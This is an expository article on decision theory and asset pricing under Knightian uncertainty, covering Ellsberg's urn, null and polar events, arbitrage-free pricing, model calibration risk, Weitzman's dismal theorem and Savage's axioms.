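# Single and multiple priors in decisions and prices under Knightian uncertainty

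## Priors, uncertainty and impossible events

A prior is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, held before the relevant evidence arrives. Decision theorists use a prior to rank the options of someone who does not know which state will occur, and mathematical finance researchers use one to describe how the prices of shares, bonds and options may move. The standard method in both fields starts from a single prior. Often, though, many priors fit the evidence about equally well, and choosing another defensible one may lead to the opposite decision or a different price. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after the American economist Frank Knight, or ambiguity.

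Theorists have answered the problem in several ways. Some keep one prior and defend the choice. Others work with a set of priors, and either judge each option by the prior under which it does worst or prefer one option to another only if it does better under every prior in the set. Others weight the priors, or penalise those that lie far from a favoured one. The proposals differ in how cautious they are and in whether everyone must settle in advance which events have probability zero, a technical point that matters a great deal.

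### Risk, uncertainty and expected utility

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities by where they come from. The chance of throwing a six follows from the symmetry of the die, and the chance that a house will burn comes from the records of many similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works can use neither method, because his situation is so nearly unique that there are no similar cases to count, so he can only form an estimate. Knight called measurable uncertainties "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the rest. He did not think the boundary was sharp, since any case fits some class if the standards of similarity are loose enough. But he insisted that the manufacturer makes two separate judgments, one about the outcome and one about how far to trust that estimate, and that his action depends on both.

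Knight thought that, for a single isolated decision, people behave the same way under uncertainty as under risk. In his view, a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls, but not how many of each, would have to bet as though the chances were equal.

Later theorists went further in that direction. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed how to read a person's subjective probabilities off the bets that she is willing to take. Leonard Savage, in 1954, joined this idea to the older theory of expected utility. He laid down axioms for consistent choice and proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as if she had one prior p over the states and a utility function U over outcomes, and ranked every option f by

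EU(f) = sum over all states s of p(s) × U(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of option f in state s. As Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, tell the history, this made the argument about measurable and unmeasurable probabilities look obsolete for some years. If choices always reveal a prior, it hardly matters whether the prior has a basis in statistics.

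Suppose the manufacturer earns 100 if he leaves the works alone. If he enlarges them, he earns 160 when demand is strong and 60 when it is weak. For simplicity, let utility equal money. Under a prior that gives strong demand a probability of one half, the expected utility of enlarging is 110, so he should enlarge them. The break-even probability of strong demand is 0.4.

In the formula, a state with p(s) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, however good or bad its outcome. If the prior gives zero probability to a fire in the new building, total ruin by fire has no influence on the decision.

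### Ellsberg's urn

Savage's result holds only for people whose choices obey his axioms. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two simple choices in which many people violate them. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. The bettor chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV, on the color of one ball drawn at random.

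| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

The frequent pattern, by Ellsberg's account, is to prefer I to II and IV to III. No single prior fits that pair of choices. Write R, B and Y for the probabilities of the three colours, and set the utility of $100 at 1 and of $0 at 0, which one can always do because the scale of utility is arbitrary. The expected utility of a bet is then just its probability of winning. To prefer I to II requires

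R > B.

To prefer IV to III requires

B + Y > R + Y, and therefore B > R.

The two inequalities contradict each other whatever the person's attitude to risk, because with two prizes the ranking of the bets depends only on the probability of winning. Setting R to its known value of 1/3 does not remove the contradiction. The preference for I over II then requires B < 1/3, so Y > 1/3, and bet III wins with a probability above 2/3. The person should therefore prefer it to bet IV, which wins with probability 2/3. A person with a prior of one third on each colour would be indifferent between the bets in each pair.

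The violated axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on states where both pay the same. On yellow, bets I and II both pay nothing, and bets III and IV both pay $100. Apart from these yellow payoffs, the two choices are identical.

The preferred bets each have a known chance of winning. A preference for bets with known probabilities over comparable bets with unknown ones is now called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg traced it to the quality of a person's information, meaning its amount, type and reliability, and whether the different pieces agree. The bettor here can rule out any prior in which red does not have probability 1/3. That leaves every prior of the form (1/3, x, 2/3 − x), with x from 0 to 2/3, and she may have no reason to base her decision on one rather than another.

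Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put hypothetical questions to colleagues, although a laboratory experiment by John Chipman on a nearly identical choice supported him. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, kept to the axioms. Others made choices that violated the axioms and still wanted to keep them after reflecting on the conflict, and Ellsberg counted Savage himself in that group. Ellsberg also noticed that Knight had imagined much the same urn but had wrongly guessed that people would bet as though the unknown proportion were even.

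### Events with probability zero

The priors in Ellsberg's family assign different probabilities to the same events. Two of them also differ in which events are impossible, since there are no black balls when x = 0 and no yellow ones when x = 2/3. For pricing, differences over what is impossible are often more serious than differences in probability, and they have their own terms. Four priors over what a share may do in the coming month are enough to illustrate most of these terms.

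| Prior | Rise | Flat | Fall | Trading halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An event is null under a prior if that prior gives it probability zero. A trading halt is null under all four priors, and a fall is null under C.

Two priors are equivalent when they have the same null events. A and B are equivalent, although they assign different probabilities to every outcome except a halt. A and C are not equivalent, because a fall is possible under A and null under C.

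Two priors are mutually singular when some event has probability one under one of them and zero under the other. C and D are mutually singular because the event "rise or flat" has probability one under C and zero under D. Watching the share for a month would settle a dispute between believers in C and D, but no single month could prove a believer in A or B wrong. A and C are not singular, because both give positive probability to a rise and to a flat month, and they are not equivalent, because only A gives positive probability to a fall.

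A set of priors is dominated if some probability, called a reference probability, has only null events that are also null under every prior in the set. The set containing C and D is dominated even though its members are mutually singular. Their average gives 1/4 to a rise, 1/4 to a flat month and 1/2 to a fall, so its only null event is a trading halt, which is also null under C and D. An average works as a reference probability for any finite list of priors, and for an infinite list if the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

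A nondominated set must therefore contain too many priors to list, even in an infinite list, and no example exists with only a few states. For example, a share might end the month at any price between 50 and 150, and the set might contain, for each price, a prior that gives it probability 1. Any reference probability can give at least 1/2 to no more than two prices, at least 1/10 to no more than ten, and so on, so the prices to which it gives positive probability can be listed. Since the prices between 50 and 150 cannot all be listed, at least one has probability 0 under the reference probability but probability 1 under one of the priors.

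An event is polar for a set of priors if it has probability zero under every prior in the set. A trading halt is polar for the set of all four priors in the table. A fall is null under C but not polar, because it is certain under D. A statement holds quasi-surely if it has probability one under every prior in the set, so it can fail only on a polar event. In the example with one prior for each price, no price is polar, although every single price would be null under a prior spread evenly over the interval from 50 to 150.

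### Pricing by replication

A prior can affect a price through its null events alone or through the exact probabilities it assigns. The smallest market that shows the difference has two assets and two states. Burzoni, Riedel and Soner (2021) call it the atom of finance in *Viability and Arbitrage under Knightian Uncertainty*. A bond costs 1 today and pays 1 + r at the end of the period. A share also costs 1 today, and at the end of the period it is worth u in a good state or d in a bad one, with u greater than d.

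An arbitrage is a trade that costs nothing, cannot lose and may gain. The market has no arbitrage exactly when d < 1 + r < u. If the share always did at least as well as the bond, one could borrow money to buy shares. If the bond always did at least as well as the share, one could sell borrowed shares and lend the proceeds.

Now take a claim, meaning a payoff that depends on which state occurs, and let it pay G in the good state and H in the bad one. Buy x shares and put y into bonds, choosing the amounts so that the portfolio pays the same as the claim in each state:

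x × u + y × (1 + r) = G

x × d + y × (1 + r) = H

Subtracting one line from the other gives x = (G − H)/(u − d). Putting that back gives y = (u × H − d × G)/((1 + r)(u − d)). The portfolio costs x + y today, and after some rearrangement the cost is

price = [p* × G + (1 − p*) × H]/(1 + r), with p* = (1 + r − d)/(u − d).

The claim must sell at this price, because at any other price one could buy the cheaper of the claim and the portfolio, sell the more expensive one, and keep the difference. Whenever there is no arbitrage, p* lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it behaves like a probability, and the price has the form of an expected value discounted at the safe rate. But p* depends only on r, u and d, and it need not match anyone's beliefs.

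Cox, Ross and Rubinstein (1979), in *Option Pricing*, price a call option on a share that costs $50 and will be worth either $100 or $25, with an interest rate of 25 per cent. The call gives the right to buy the share for $50 at the end of the period, so it pays $50 or nothing. With u = 2, d = 0.5 and p* = 0.75/1.5 = 1/2, the call is worth (1/2 × 50)/1.25 = $20. Replication gives the same price. A trader could sell three calls, buy two shares for $100 and borrow $40. If the share goes to $100, the two shares bring in $200, which covers $150 owed on the calls and $50 on the loan. If it goes to $25, the shares bring in $50, which repays the loan, and the calls pay nothing. The position ends at zero either way, so it must cost zero to set up, and the three calls must sell for $60. At $25 a call, the trader would make $15 at the start and owe nothing later.

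An optimist who thinks the share has a 90 per cent chance of rising expects the call to pay $45, or $36 after discounting. A pessimist who puts the chance at 20 per cent gets $8. Both should still trade the call at $20. The optimist has no reason to pay more, since two thirds of a share, bought partly with a loan of $13.33, would give her the same payoff for $20 of her own money.

The prior still matters because it determines which states are possible. If a prior gives the rise probability zero, the share is certain to lose half its value under that prior, and selling it short while lending the proceeds is a sure gain at today's prices. If the rise is certain, buying on credit is a sure gain instead. Any prior that gives both states positive probability leads to a price of $20, and all such priors are equivalent. The disagreement between 90 and 20 per cent therefore does not matter, though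 one between 1 per cent and zero would.

Cox and colleagues assume idealised trading, with no transaction costs, no taxes and a single interest rate at which anyone can borrow or lend as much as they like. Their result gives the price of the call relative to that of the share, but does not explain why the share costs $50.

### The theorem of Harrison and Kreps

The two-state market illustrates a general theorem that goes back to *Martingales and arbitrage in multiperiod securities markets* (Harrison and Kreps, 1979). A martingale measure is a probability under which every traded asset has the same expected return as the safe asset. Prices discounted at the safe rate are then a martingale, which Duffie (1994) loosely describes as a process whose value at any time is an unbiased predictor of its later values. By the theorem, for a given prior P, prices are free of arbitrage if and only if there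 is a martingale measure Q equivalent to P. Burzoni and colleagues give the result in economic terms, as the existence of such a Q is also what allows the prices to arise in a competitive equilibrium.

One half of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose that Q exists, and that some trade costs nothing and, under P, never loses and gains with positive probability. Since P and Q have the same null events, the trade also never loses and gains with positive probability under Q, so its expected value under Q is above zero. But every traded asset's expected return under Q is the safe return, so a trade that costs nothing must have an expected value of zero under Q. Hence no such trade exists.

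P and Q must have the same null events, because otherwise there would be an arbitrage. If an event had zero probability under Q but was possible under P, a claim on it would be free, and owning the claim would be an arbitrage. If an event had positive probability under Q but was null under P, a claim on it would have a positive price and never pay, so selling the claim would be an arbitrage.

The other half, that a suitable Q exists whenever there is no arbitrage, is harder to prove. In models with continuous trading, it needs a stricter no-arbitrage condition that also excludes certain limits of trades. Föllmer and Schied (2013, *Probabilistic aspects of finance*) credit the definitive form of this result to Freddy Delbaen and Walter Schachermayer.

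When there is exactly one equivalent martingale measure Q, trading can replicate every claim and each claim has exactly one price. Föllmer and Schied observe that the original prior then matters only for determining which events have probability zero. They warn against reading Q as a forecast, since its role is to keep prices consistent with one another.

### When the numbers matter

Replication fails when there are more sources of uncertainty than traded assets to hedge them. This happens in the example of Cox and colleagues if there is a third state, in which the $50 share ends at $62.50 and so earns exactly the 25 per cent interest rate. The call then pays $50, $12.50 or nothing. No mixture of shares and bonds matches all three payoffs, because the value of any such mixture plots as a straight line against the share price, and the call's three payoffs do not lie on one line.

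Many martingale measures now exist. Under each of them the expected share price must be $62.50, so the rise to $100 and the fall to $25 must have equal probabilities. Call that common probability h, which can be anything between 0 and 1/2. The call is then worth

[50 × h + 12.5 × (1 − 2h)]/1.25 = 10 + 20h,

which is any amount strictly between $10 and $20. Absence of arbitrage goes no further than that range.

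To get a single number, someone has to choose a criterion, and the probabilities in the prior then matter again. A common choice is the portfolio of shares and bonds that minimises the average squared hedging error under the prior. Suppose two traders use this criterion and agree that all three states can happen. One gives the rise and the fall a probability of 10 per cent each, and the other gives them 40 per cent each. Both will hold two thirds of a share, but the first needs a starting capital of $12 and the second needs $18. Their priors are equivalent, and in the two-state market they would have agreed. Föllmer and Schied locate the prior's influence in such incomplete markets at the level of preferences, where it determines how much weight a trader puts on each way the hedge can fail.

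The numbers also matter for the prices that replication takes as given. In an equilibrium model an investor pays for a claim according to how likely each state is and how much she would value extra money in it:

price = sum over all states s of p(s) × M(s) × X(s).

Here X(s) is the claim's payoff and M(s) is how much consumption she would give up today for one more unit in state s if that state were certain. Suppose she consumes 100 today and 50 in a recession, has logarithmic utility and does not discount the future. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to her at 50 as at 100, so M is 2 in the recession. A claim that pays $1 only in the recession then costs 4 cents if the recession has a probability of 2 per cent, and 8 cents if the probability is 4 per cent.

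The products p(s) × M(s), scaled so that they add up to one, are a martingale measure. Burzoni and colleagues, in a 2019 preprint of their paper, accordingly speak of risk-adjusted probabilities. The two accounts are therefore consistent. In the two-state market one can compute p* from the share price without knowing anyone's beliefs, but beliefs and tastes helped to set that price. If everyone became more pessimistic, the $50 share would probably fall, and the call would fall with it.

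### Growth and volatility in the Black–Scholes model

The best-known pricing formula in finance comes from a model that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 and Robert Merton extended the same year. Under their prior, a share price moves continuously and at random, with an expected growth rate μ and a volatility σ, which measures the size of the fluctuations around that growth. Cox and colleagues showed that stringing together many copies of the two-state market and letting each period shrink leads to this prior.

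In that construction, over a period of length t, the share moves up by the factor u = e^(σ√t) or down by the factor d = e^(−σ√t), so volatility fixes u and d. Growth affects only the probability of the upward move, which is one half plus a small term that rises with μ. The replication argument uses r, u and d but not this probability, so in the limit the option price depends on σ and not on μ.

For a call with strike price K and time T to run, on a share that now costs S and pays no dividends, the result is

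price = S × N(a) − K × e^(−rT) × N(b),

where a = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T]/(σ√T) and b = a − σ√T. N is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is now the continuously compounded interest rate. With S and K both at 100, an interest rate of zero and one year to run, a volatility of 20 per cent gives a price of 7.97. That figure is the same for an investor who expects the share to grow by 15 per cent and for one who expects it to shrink by 5. Raise the volatility to 30 per cent and the price becomes 11.92.

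Uncertainty about growth and uncertainty about volatility also affect null events differently. Over a fixed period, priors that differ only in a constant growth rate are equivalent, so the theorem of Harrison and Kreps still holds when growth is uncertain. Priors with different constant volatilities are mutually singular, because volatility can be determined from a continuously observed price path. Burzoni and colleagues consider an investor who knows only that volatility stays within some interval, and conclude that no single probability has the same null events as the resulting set of priors.

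## Why the choice of one prior is fragile

If an investor knows only that volatility lies within some interval, the Black–Scholes formula gives a range of option prices rather than a single one. The one-year call costs 3.99 at a volatility of 10 per cent, 7.97 at 20 per cent and 11.92 at 30 per cent. When the strike equals the current share price and the interest rate is zero, the price is approximately 0.4 × S × σ × √T, so halving the volatility roughly halves the price.

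A trader might sell the call for 7.97 and hedge it as though volatility were 20 per cent, when it turns out to be 30. To keep her hedge in line she must buy shares after each rise and sell them after each fall, at a cost that grows with the square of the move. The 7.97 covers only the moves expected at 20 per cent volatility. In the idealised model she loses money on every path the share price can take, and if the share price has no trend her average loss is just under 4, about half of what she received.

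If volatility never changed, the trader could soon rule out at least one of the three figures. With a year of daily returns, about 250 of them, the trader could estimate a volatility of 20 per cent with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. But the volatility of share indices has been near 10 per cent in some calm years and above 30 per cent in some crisis years, so the trader has to judge what kind of year is coming.

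### Different models, the same quotes

Traders mostly avoid that judgment by taking volatility from the market. They calibrate a model by adjusting its parameters until it reproduces the prices of heavily traded options, then use it to price claims that have no market quote. A pricing model in this sense is a martingale measure. The Black–Scholes model has one free parameter, so it can generally match only one quote, while richer models can match many. In *If Not Now, Then When?* (2026), Bruno Dupire's model, in which volatility varies with the date and the share price, reproduces 100 option prices with a mean error of 0.74 per cent.

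Even a perfect fit leaves a lot open. An ordinary call pays according to the share price on one date, and many other claims depend on the path the price takes to get there. Consider a share that costs 100 today, will be at 90 or 110 in one month, and will be at 80, 100 or 120 in two. Interest is zero. Two models give the six possible paths these probabilities:

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
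| 110, then 120 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 110, then 100 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 110, then 80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 90, then 120 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 90, then 100 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 90, then 80 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Under both models the share is equally likely to be at 90 or 110 after one month, and after two months it is at 80, 100 or 120 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Every ordinary call for one or two months therefore has the same price under both. The share's expected change is zero at every point, so both models are also martingale measures. But they give different prices for a knock-out call that pays like the two-month call with a strike of 100 but becomes worthless if the share reaches 110 after one month. This call pays only on the path from 90 to 120, where it pays 20. Its price is 0 under Model 1 and 0.05 × 20 = 1 under Model 2. Any mixture of the two models fits the quotes equally well, so every price from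 0 to 1 is consistent with the quotes.

In 2004 Wim Schoutens, Erwin Simons and Jurgen Tistaert used real quotes to show how large the effect can be. In *A perfect calibration! Now what?* they fitted seven models to 144 calls on the Eurostoxx 50 index from 7 October 2003, with maturities from one month to five years. Two of the models were versions of Steven Heston's, in which volatility fluctuates at random, one with jumps in the index and one without. In another, due to Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and Neil Shephard, volatility jumps. In the remaining four the index moves entirely by jumps, whose pace varies at random. The average error was about half a per cent of the mean option price for every model.

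The prices were much further apart for claims without quotes. The slides *Calibration Risk for Exotic Options in the Heston model* list a range of 15 per cent for lookback options, whose strike depends on the highest or lowest level the index has reached, and 40 per cent for cliquets, which pay a sum of capped and floored returns over successive periods. The range was 200 per cent for barrier options, which include the knock-out call.

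Spreads this wide do not always appear. In the student thesis *Barrier Option Pricing*, Westermark fitted four models to the same 144 calls and found that they gave very similar prices for barrier options. Only the Black–Scholes price was far off, for barriers far from the current index level. But all four models were Heston's model or extensions of it, so the agreement probably reflects how similar the models are more than how closely the quotes determine barrier prices.

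Airoldi (2025), in *A High-Level Framework for Practically Model-Independent Pricing*, makes a stronger case for agreement between models. He simulates price paths from three different models, reweights the paths until they match the market quotes exactly, and then looks for the highest and lowest prices that a reverse cliquet can still have. The differences between the models shrink to a few cents, but matching the quotes is not enough to achieve this. Airoldi also penalises uneven weights on the paths and dispersion in future volatilities, and compares these penalties to Occam's razor. A trader who doubts that the market favours the simplest explanation has no reason to accept such a narrow price range.

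No model fits every quote exactly, so someone who has chosen a model must still decide how to measure its errors. They can be measured in price or in volatility, squared or absolute, in money or in per cent. Detlefsen and Härdle (2006), in *Calibration risk for exotic options*, found that this choice alone changed the prices of exotic options, often by more than the usual profit margin on them. Westermark found little effect, though on barrier options and a single day's data. Guillaume and Schoutens (2015), in *Bid-Ask Spread for Exotic Options under Conic Finance*, counted 26 plausible ways to calibrate one model with three parameters. On S&P 500 index options, the fits were best in the worst months of the 2008–2009 crisis, because the gap between quoted buying and selling prices had widened and the model's prices landed inside it more easily.

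### Cont's measure of model uncertainty

Rama Cont turned spreads of this kind into a measure. Cont, in *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments*, which appeared in 2006, starts from a list of benchmark claims with market quotes. He then collects a set of models, each of which prices every benchmark within its quoted bid–ask spread. For any other claim X the measure is

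μ(X) = highest price of X in the set − lowest price of X in the set.

In the two-month example, μ is 1 for the knock-out call and 0 for the ordinary call. Because μ is an amount of money, a bank can compare it with the claim's market value or set aside a reserve against it. It does not change when the holder adds a trade in the underlying share, and it is zero for a claim that such trades can replicate under every model in the set. For a mix of claims, μ is at most the weighted average of their separate values. Adding benchmarks cannot raise μ, because fewer models then qualify. Cont insisted on calibration because the range of prices over all martingale measures equivalent to a given prior is often too wide to be useful. He preferred a range to an average over models because few traders could say how probable each model is.

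His best example compares a jump model with a Dupire model fitted to the jump model's call prices. The two give the same prices for all calls with maturities between 0.1 and 1 year and strikes within 10 per cent of the current price. An at-the-money call for 0.2 years costs 3.54 under both. A call with the same maturity that knocks out at 110 costs 2.73 under the Dupire model and 1.63 under the jump model. The gap of 1.10 is 40 per cent of the higher price.

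Fitting many models precisely takes a lot of computing, so Cont also proposed a version in which a poor fit counts against a model without excluding it. To find the highest price for X, one subtracts each model's total error on the benchmarks from its price and takes the maximum, and to find the lowest, one adds the error and takes the minimum. A model that prices X at 5 and misprices the benchmarks by 0.8 in total enters the search for the maximum as 4.2. In both versions, the result depends on which models one includes. Cont acknowledged this, and hoped that the market's agreement on a few standard models for each type of asset would make it manageable.

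Banks have lost money this way. Cont recalls that in March 1997 Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced a loss of $83 million because its pricing model had overvalued a portfolio of interest-rate swaps and options, and that NatWest lost £50 million on mispriced interest-rate options a few weeks later. Fusai, Marena and Kyriakou note that bank supervisors on the Basel Committee now require institutions to consider explicit valuation adjustments for complex products, to cover both wrong models and wrong parameters.

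### The variance of growth and the equity premium

In these examples every prior gives a finite price, but Martin Weitzman found a case in which a very ordinary prior does not. His case concerns the equity premium, the extra return that investors earn on shares over safe assets. In the United States this premium has averaged roughly 6 percentage points a year over the long run, far more than the standard model predicts.

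In that model, consumption grows by a factor e^x over the coming year, and an extra unit of consumption next year is worth e^(−γx) times as much as one today, apart from a constant discount. The number γ measures aversion to risk. The price today of one sure unit next year is then proportional to the expected value of e^(−γx). If x has a normal distribution with known mean m and variance v, this is

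E[e^(−γx)] = e^(−γm + γ²v/2),

and the premium on a share that pays out aggregate consumption is γ × v. Annual consumption growth has a standard deviation of about 2 per cent, so v is 0.0004. Even with γ at 10, which most economists think high, the premium comes to 0.4 per cent.

Weitzman's 2007 paper *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles* drops the assumption that investors know v. They start with a prior over v and update it as growth figures arrive. Under the textbook choice, the inverse-gamma prior, the density for large v falls off like v^(−a−1), and each new observation raises a by one half. Growth then has a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme years far more probability than a normal distribution does. Pricing the sure unit requires averaging e^(γ²v/2) over the possible values of v. Because this exponential grows faster than any power of v, the average is infinite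 no matter how many observations investors have.

An upper limit on v makes everything finite again, but the premium then depends on the limit. Weitzman showed that for a sample of any size, some prior produces any desired premium, including 6 per cent. John Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* had made the more general point in 2001 that, with the usual utility functions, expected utility can exist when growth is normal with a known variance but fail to exist when the variance is uncertain. The expected-utility formula may therefore give a number under one prior but not under another that fits the data about equally well.

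The infinity comes from the weight the investor must give to volatilities that no economy has come near. With γ at 4 and a century of annual data, a is about 50. The product of v^(−51) and e^(8v) then shrinks until v reaches about 6.4, and grows after that. A variance of 6.4 means a standard deviation of about 250 per cent a year, whereas the standard deviation on record is 2 per cent.

Gurdip Bakshi and Georgios Skoulakis pressed this objection in *Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?* (2010). They confined volatility to a bounded range, so that expected utility and all prices are finite, and found that only a prior with implausibly large uncertainty about volatility would reproduce the historical premium and interest rate. This seriously weakens Weitzman's explanation of the premium. But they also found that the implausible and realistic priors gave almost the same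 probability of a disastrous fall in consumption, while making opposite predictions for asset prices. Evidence on how often disasters happen would therefore hardly help in choosing between the priors, so Weitzman's point about sensitivity to the prior still holds.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman applied the same mathematics to climate policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and called the result the dismal theorem. The argument has five steps.

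1. Let C be consumption in the distant future, with today's consumption set at 1. The amount society should give up today for one extra sure unit then is β × E[C^(−γ)], where β is a discount factor.
2. Warming lowers C. How much warming will follow from a given amount of greenhouse gas depends on a scale parameter that nobody knows, and scientists have only finitely many observations of it.
3. A prior that favours no particular size for this parameter falls off as a power of it. After any finite number of observations the updated distribution still has a tail of that kind. The probability that ln C lies below −y then shrinks only as a power of y.
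4. When ln C equals −y, the value of an extra unit is e^(γy), which grows exponentially. Its expected value is infinite.
5. To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a floor under consumption and tied it to the value people place on a statistical life. As that value rises, the floor sinks towards zero and the amount in step 1 grows without limit.

With γ at 2, a chance of 1 in 1,000 that consumption falls to 1 per cent of today's level adds 0.001 × 100² = 10 to the expectation. A chance of 1 in 10,000 that it falls to 0.1 per cent adds 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100. The less likely event adds ten times as much, and nobody has data on either. Weitzman used published estimates of climate sensitivity, with an allowance for feedbacks, to arrive at very rough odds of 5 per cent for eventual warming above 10°C and 1 per cent for warming above 20°C.

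The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* the same year. He agreed that the choice of distribution matters greatly, but thought that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. It requires the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would give up almost everything to remove a tiny risk of extinction, for example from an asteroid, and no society behaves that way. When he ran his own climate-economy model with very high climate sensitivity, catastrophe followed only if damages were also extreme and governments failed to act.

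Antony Millner sorted the objections in his 2013 paper *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*. One group of critics held that the theorem does not bear on cost–benefit analysis. The first extra unit of guaranteed consumption can have infinite value per unit at the margin without having infinite total value, because that unit itself puts a floor under consumption. Another group doubted the fat tail. Millner agreed with both groups about Weitzman's original model, but argued that the model can be extended to meet their objections. He found the objections to the utility function much stronger, but accepting them means deciding how bad a catastrophe is, which is hard. Some standard ways of combining individual preferences make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when it is only finitely bad for each person. Millner's own proposal borrows from population ethics and gives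 catastrophes less weight. This approach makes the answer less sensitive to the prior but more sensitive to an ethical choice.

### Why more data does not always help

More observations would settle many disputes between priors, but not those about rare events. Thomas Rietz and later Robert Barro explained the equity premium by the risk of economic disasters. In a simple version, consumption and shares both lose a fraction b in a disaster, which has probability p each year, and the disaster adds

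p × b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

to the premium. With a loss of 40 per cent and γ at 4, this is 2.7 percentage points if p is 1 per cent and 5.4 if p is 2 per cent. A century without a disaster has a probability of 37 per cent in the first case and 13 per cent in the second. The record would therefore favour the lower figure by less than 3 to 1. It would take almost 300 disaster-free years to reach 20 to 1.

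Economists who build such models often get round this by choosing the value of p that makes the model match share prices, but p was supposed to explain those prices. Hui Chen, Winston Wei Dou and Leonid Kogan call this hidden ingredient "dark matter" because, like dark matter in astronomy, it is inferred from its effects and not seen directly. *Measuring "Dark Matter" in Asset Pricing Models*, published in 2024, compares how precisely the data on consumption or dividends alone determine a model's parameters with how precisely they can be estimated once the model also has to fit asset prices. The gain can be expressed as how many times longer the consumption record would have to be to give the same precision. When this number is large, even the best statistical tests have little power to reject the model, and the model tends to fit new data poorly. The paper applies the measure to models with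 rare disasters and to models with small, persistent shifts in growth.

Economists call a parameter like p weakly identified because very different values fit the evidence almost equally well. Average growth is another example. For a share with a volatility of 20 per cent, an estimate of average annual growth from a hundred years of prices has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Recording the price every minute would not reduce the error, because the estimate depends only on the first and last prices. Option models have weakly identified parameters too. Cont describes quite different volatility functions that all fit the same 150 or so quotes for options on the German DAX index on 13 June 2001. They differ most at short horizons, because the prices of short-dated options depend little on volatility.

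Old data can also stop being relevant. Practitioners respond by recalibrating their models, often daily, although the models assume that the parameters never change. Feng, Rudd and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the Model Risk Inherent in the Calibration and Recalibration*, used Apple and Google options to measure the error of fit and the risk created by changing the parameters. Recalibrating more often reduced the error of fit but raised the risk from changing the parameters, with little change in the total. Moving from Black–Scholes to Heston's model was counterproductive for a user who wanted protection against bad cases.

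Frydman, Johansen and colleagues (2021) go furthest in *Asset Prices Under Knightian Uncertainty*. In their model, the parameter that sets the level of company earnings shifts at times and by amounts that follow no probability law, so even an infinitely long record would not determine its future values. They assume only that the parameter stays within a fixed interval. The interval has to be wide to allow for past booms and busts, but they let investors use a narrower one, which may change with market sentiment as well as earnings news.

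## The case for keeping a single prior

Defenders of the single prior, who usually call themselves Bayesians, can accept that another defensible prior would sometimes reverse a decision or move a price. But they argue that anyone who does not act on one prior will break some rule of consistent choice that she would want to follow. They add that a single prior leaves enough room for doubt, because a person can assign probabilities to models as well as to outcomes.

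### Savage's axioms and theorem

Most of the argument rests on Savage's theorem. His axioms concern a person who ranks options, where an option fixes an outcome for every state. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, set out the six that matter when each option has finitely many possible outcomes. In plain words they are:

1. She can compare any two options, and her ranking is transitive, so that if she ranks f above g and g above h, she ranks f above h.
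2. If two options have the same outcome in some event, replacing that shared outcome by another shared outcome does not change how she ranks them.
3. If she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers to have it in any single event, other things equal, unless she treats the event as impossible.
4. Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
5. She prefers some outcome to some other outcome.
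6. If she prefers f to g, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the outcome of f or g on any one of them leaves her preference as it was.

Savage defended the second axiom with a story about a businessman considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without knowing. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used the term "sure-thing principle" for this informal idea, which lay behind both the second and third axioms. Later writers mostly reserve it for the second.

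Baccelli and Hartmann also prove that, given the first axiom, the second amounts to a rule about comparing options piece by piece. If the states are divided into events, and f is at least as good as g on each event when the outcomes elsewhere are held fixed, then f is at least as good overall. Ellsberg's bettor breaks this rule when she prefers bet I to bet II but bet IV to bet III. Her defence is that yellow matters to the second choice because black and yellow together make up exactly 60 balls, so a prize on both has a known chance. A Bayesian answers that only one ball will come out, and if it is yellow, bets III and IV pay the same. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, add that people who choose as she does will also let sunk costs sway them and will avoid information.

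Savage proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks options by expected utility, with exactly one prior and a utility function that is unique once its zero and unit are chosen. The choices of the manufacturer who may enlarge his works illustrate roughly where these probabilities and utilities come from. Suppose he regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses as equally likely, meaning that he does not care which one he bets on. If he would rather bet on strong demand than on any 614 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 615 of them than on strong demand, his probability of strong demand is 0.6 to within a thousandth. More tosses make the figure more exact. For his utilities, we can set the utility of earning 60 at 0 and of earning 160 at 1. If he is indifferent between a sure 100 and a 40 per cent chance of 160 with 60 otherwise, the utility of 100 is 0.4.

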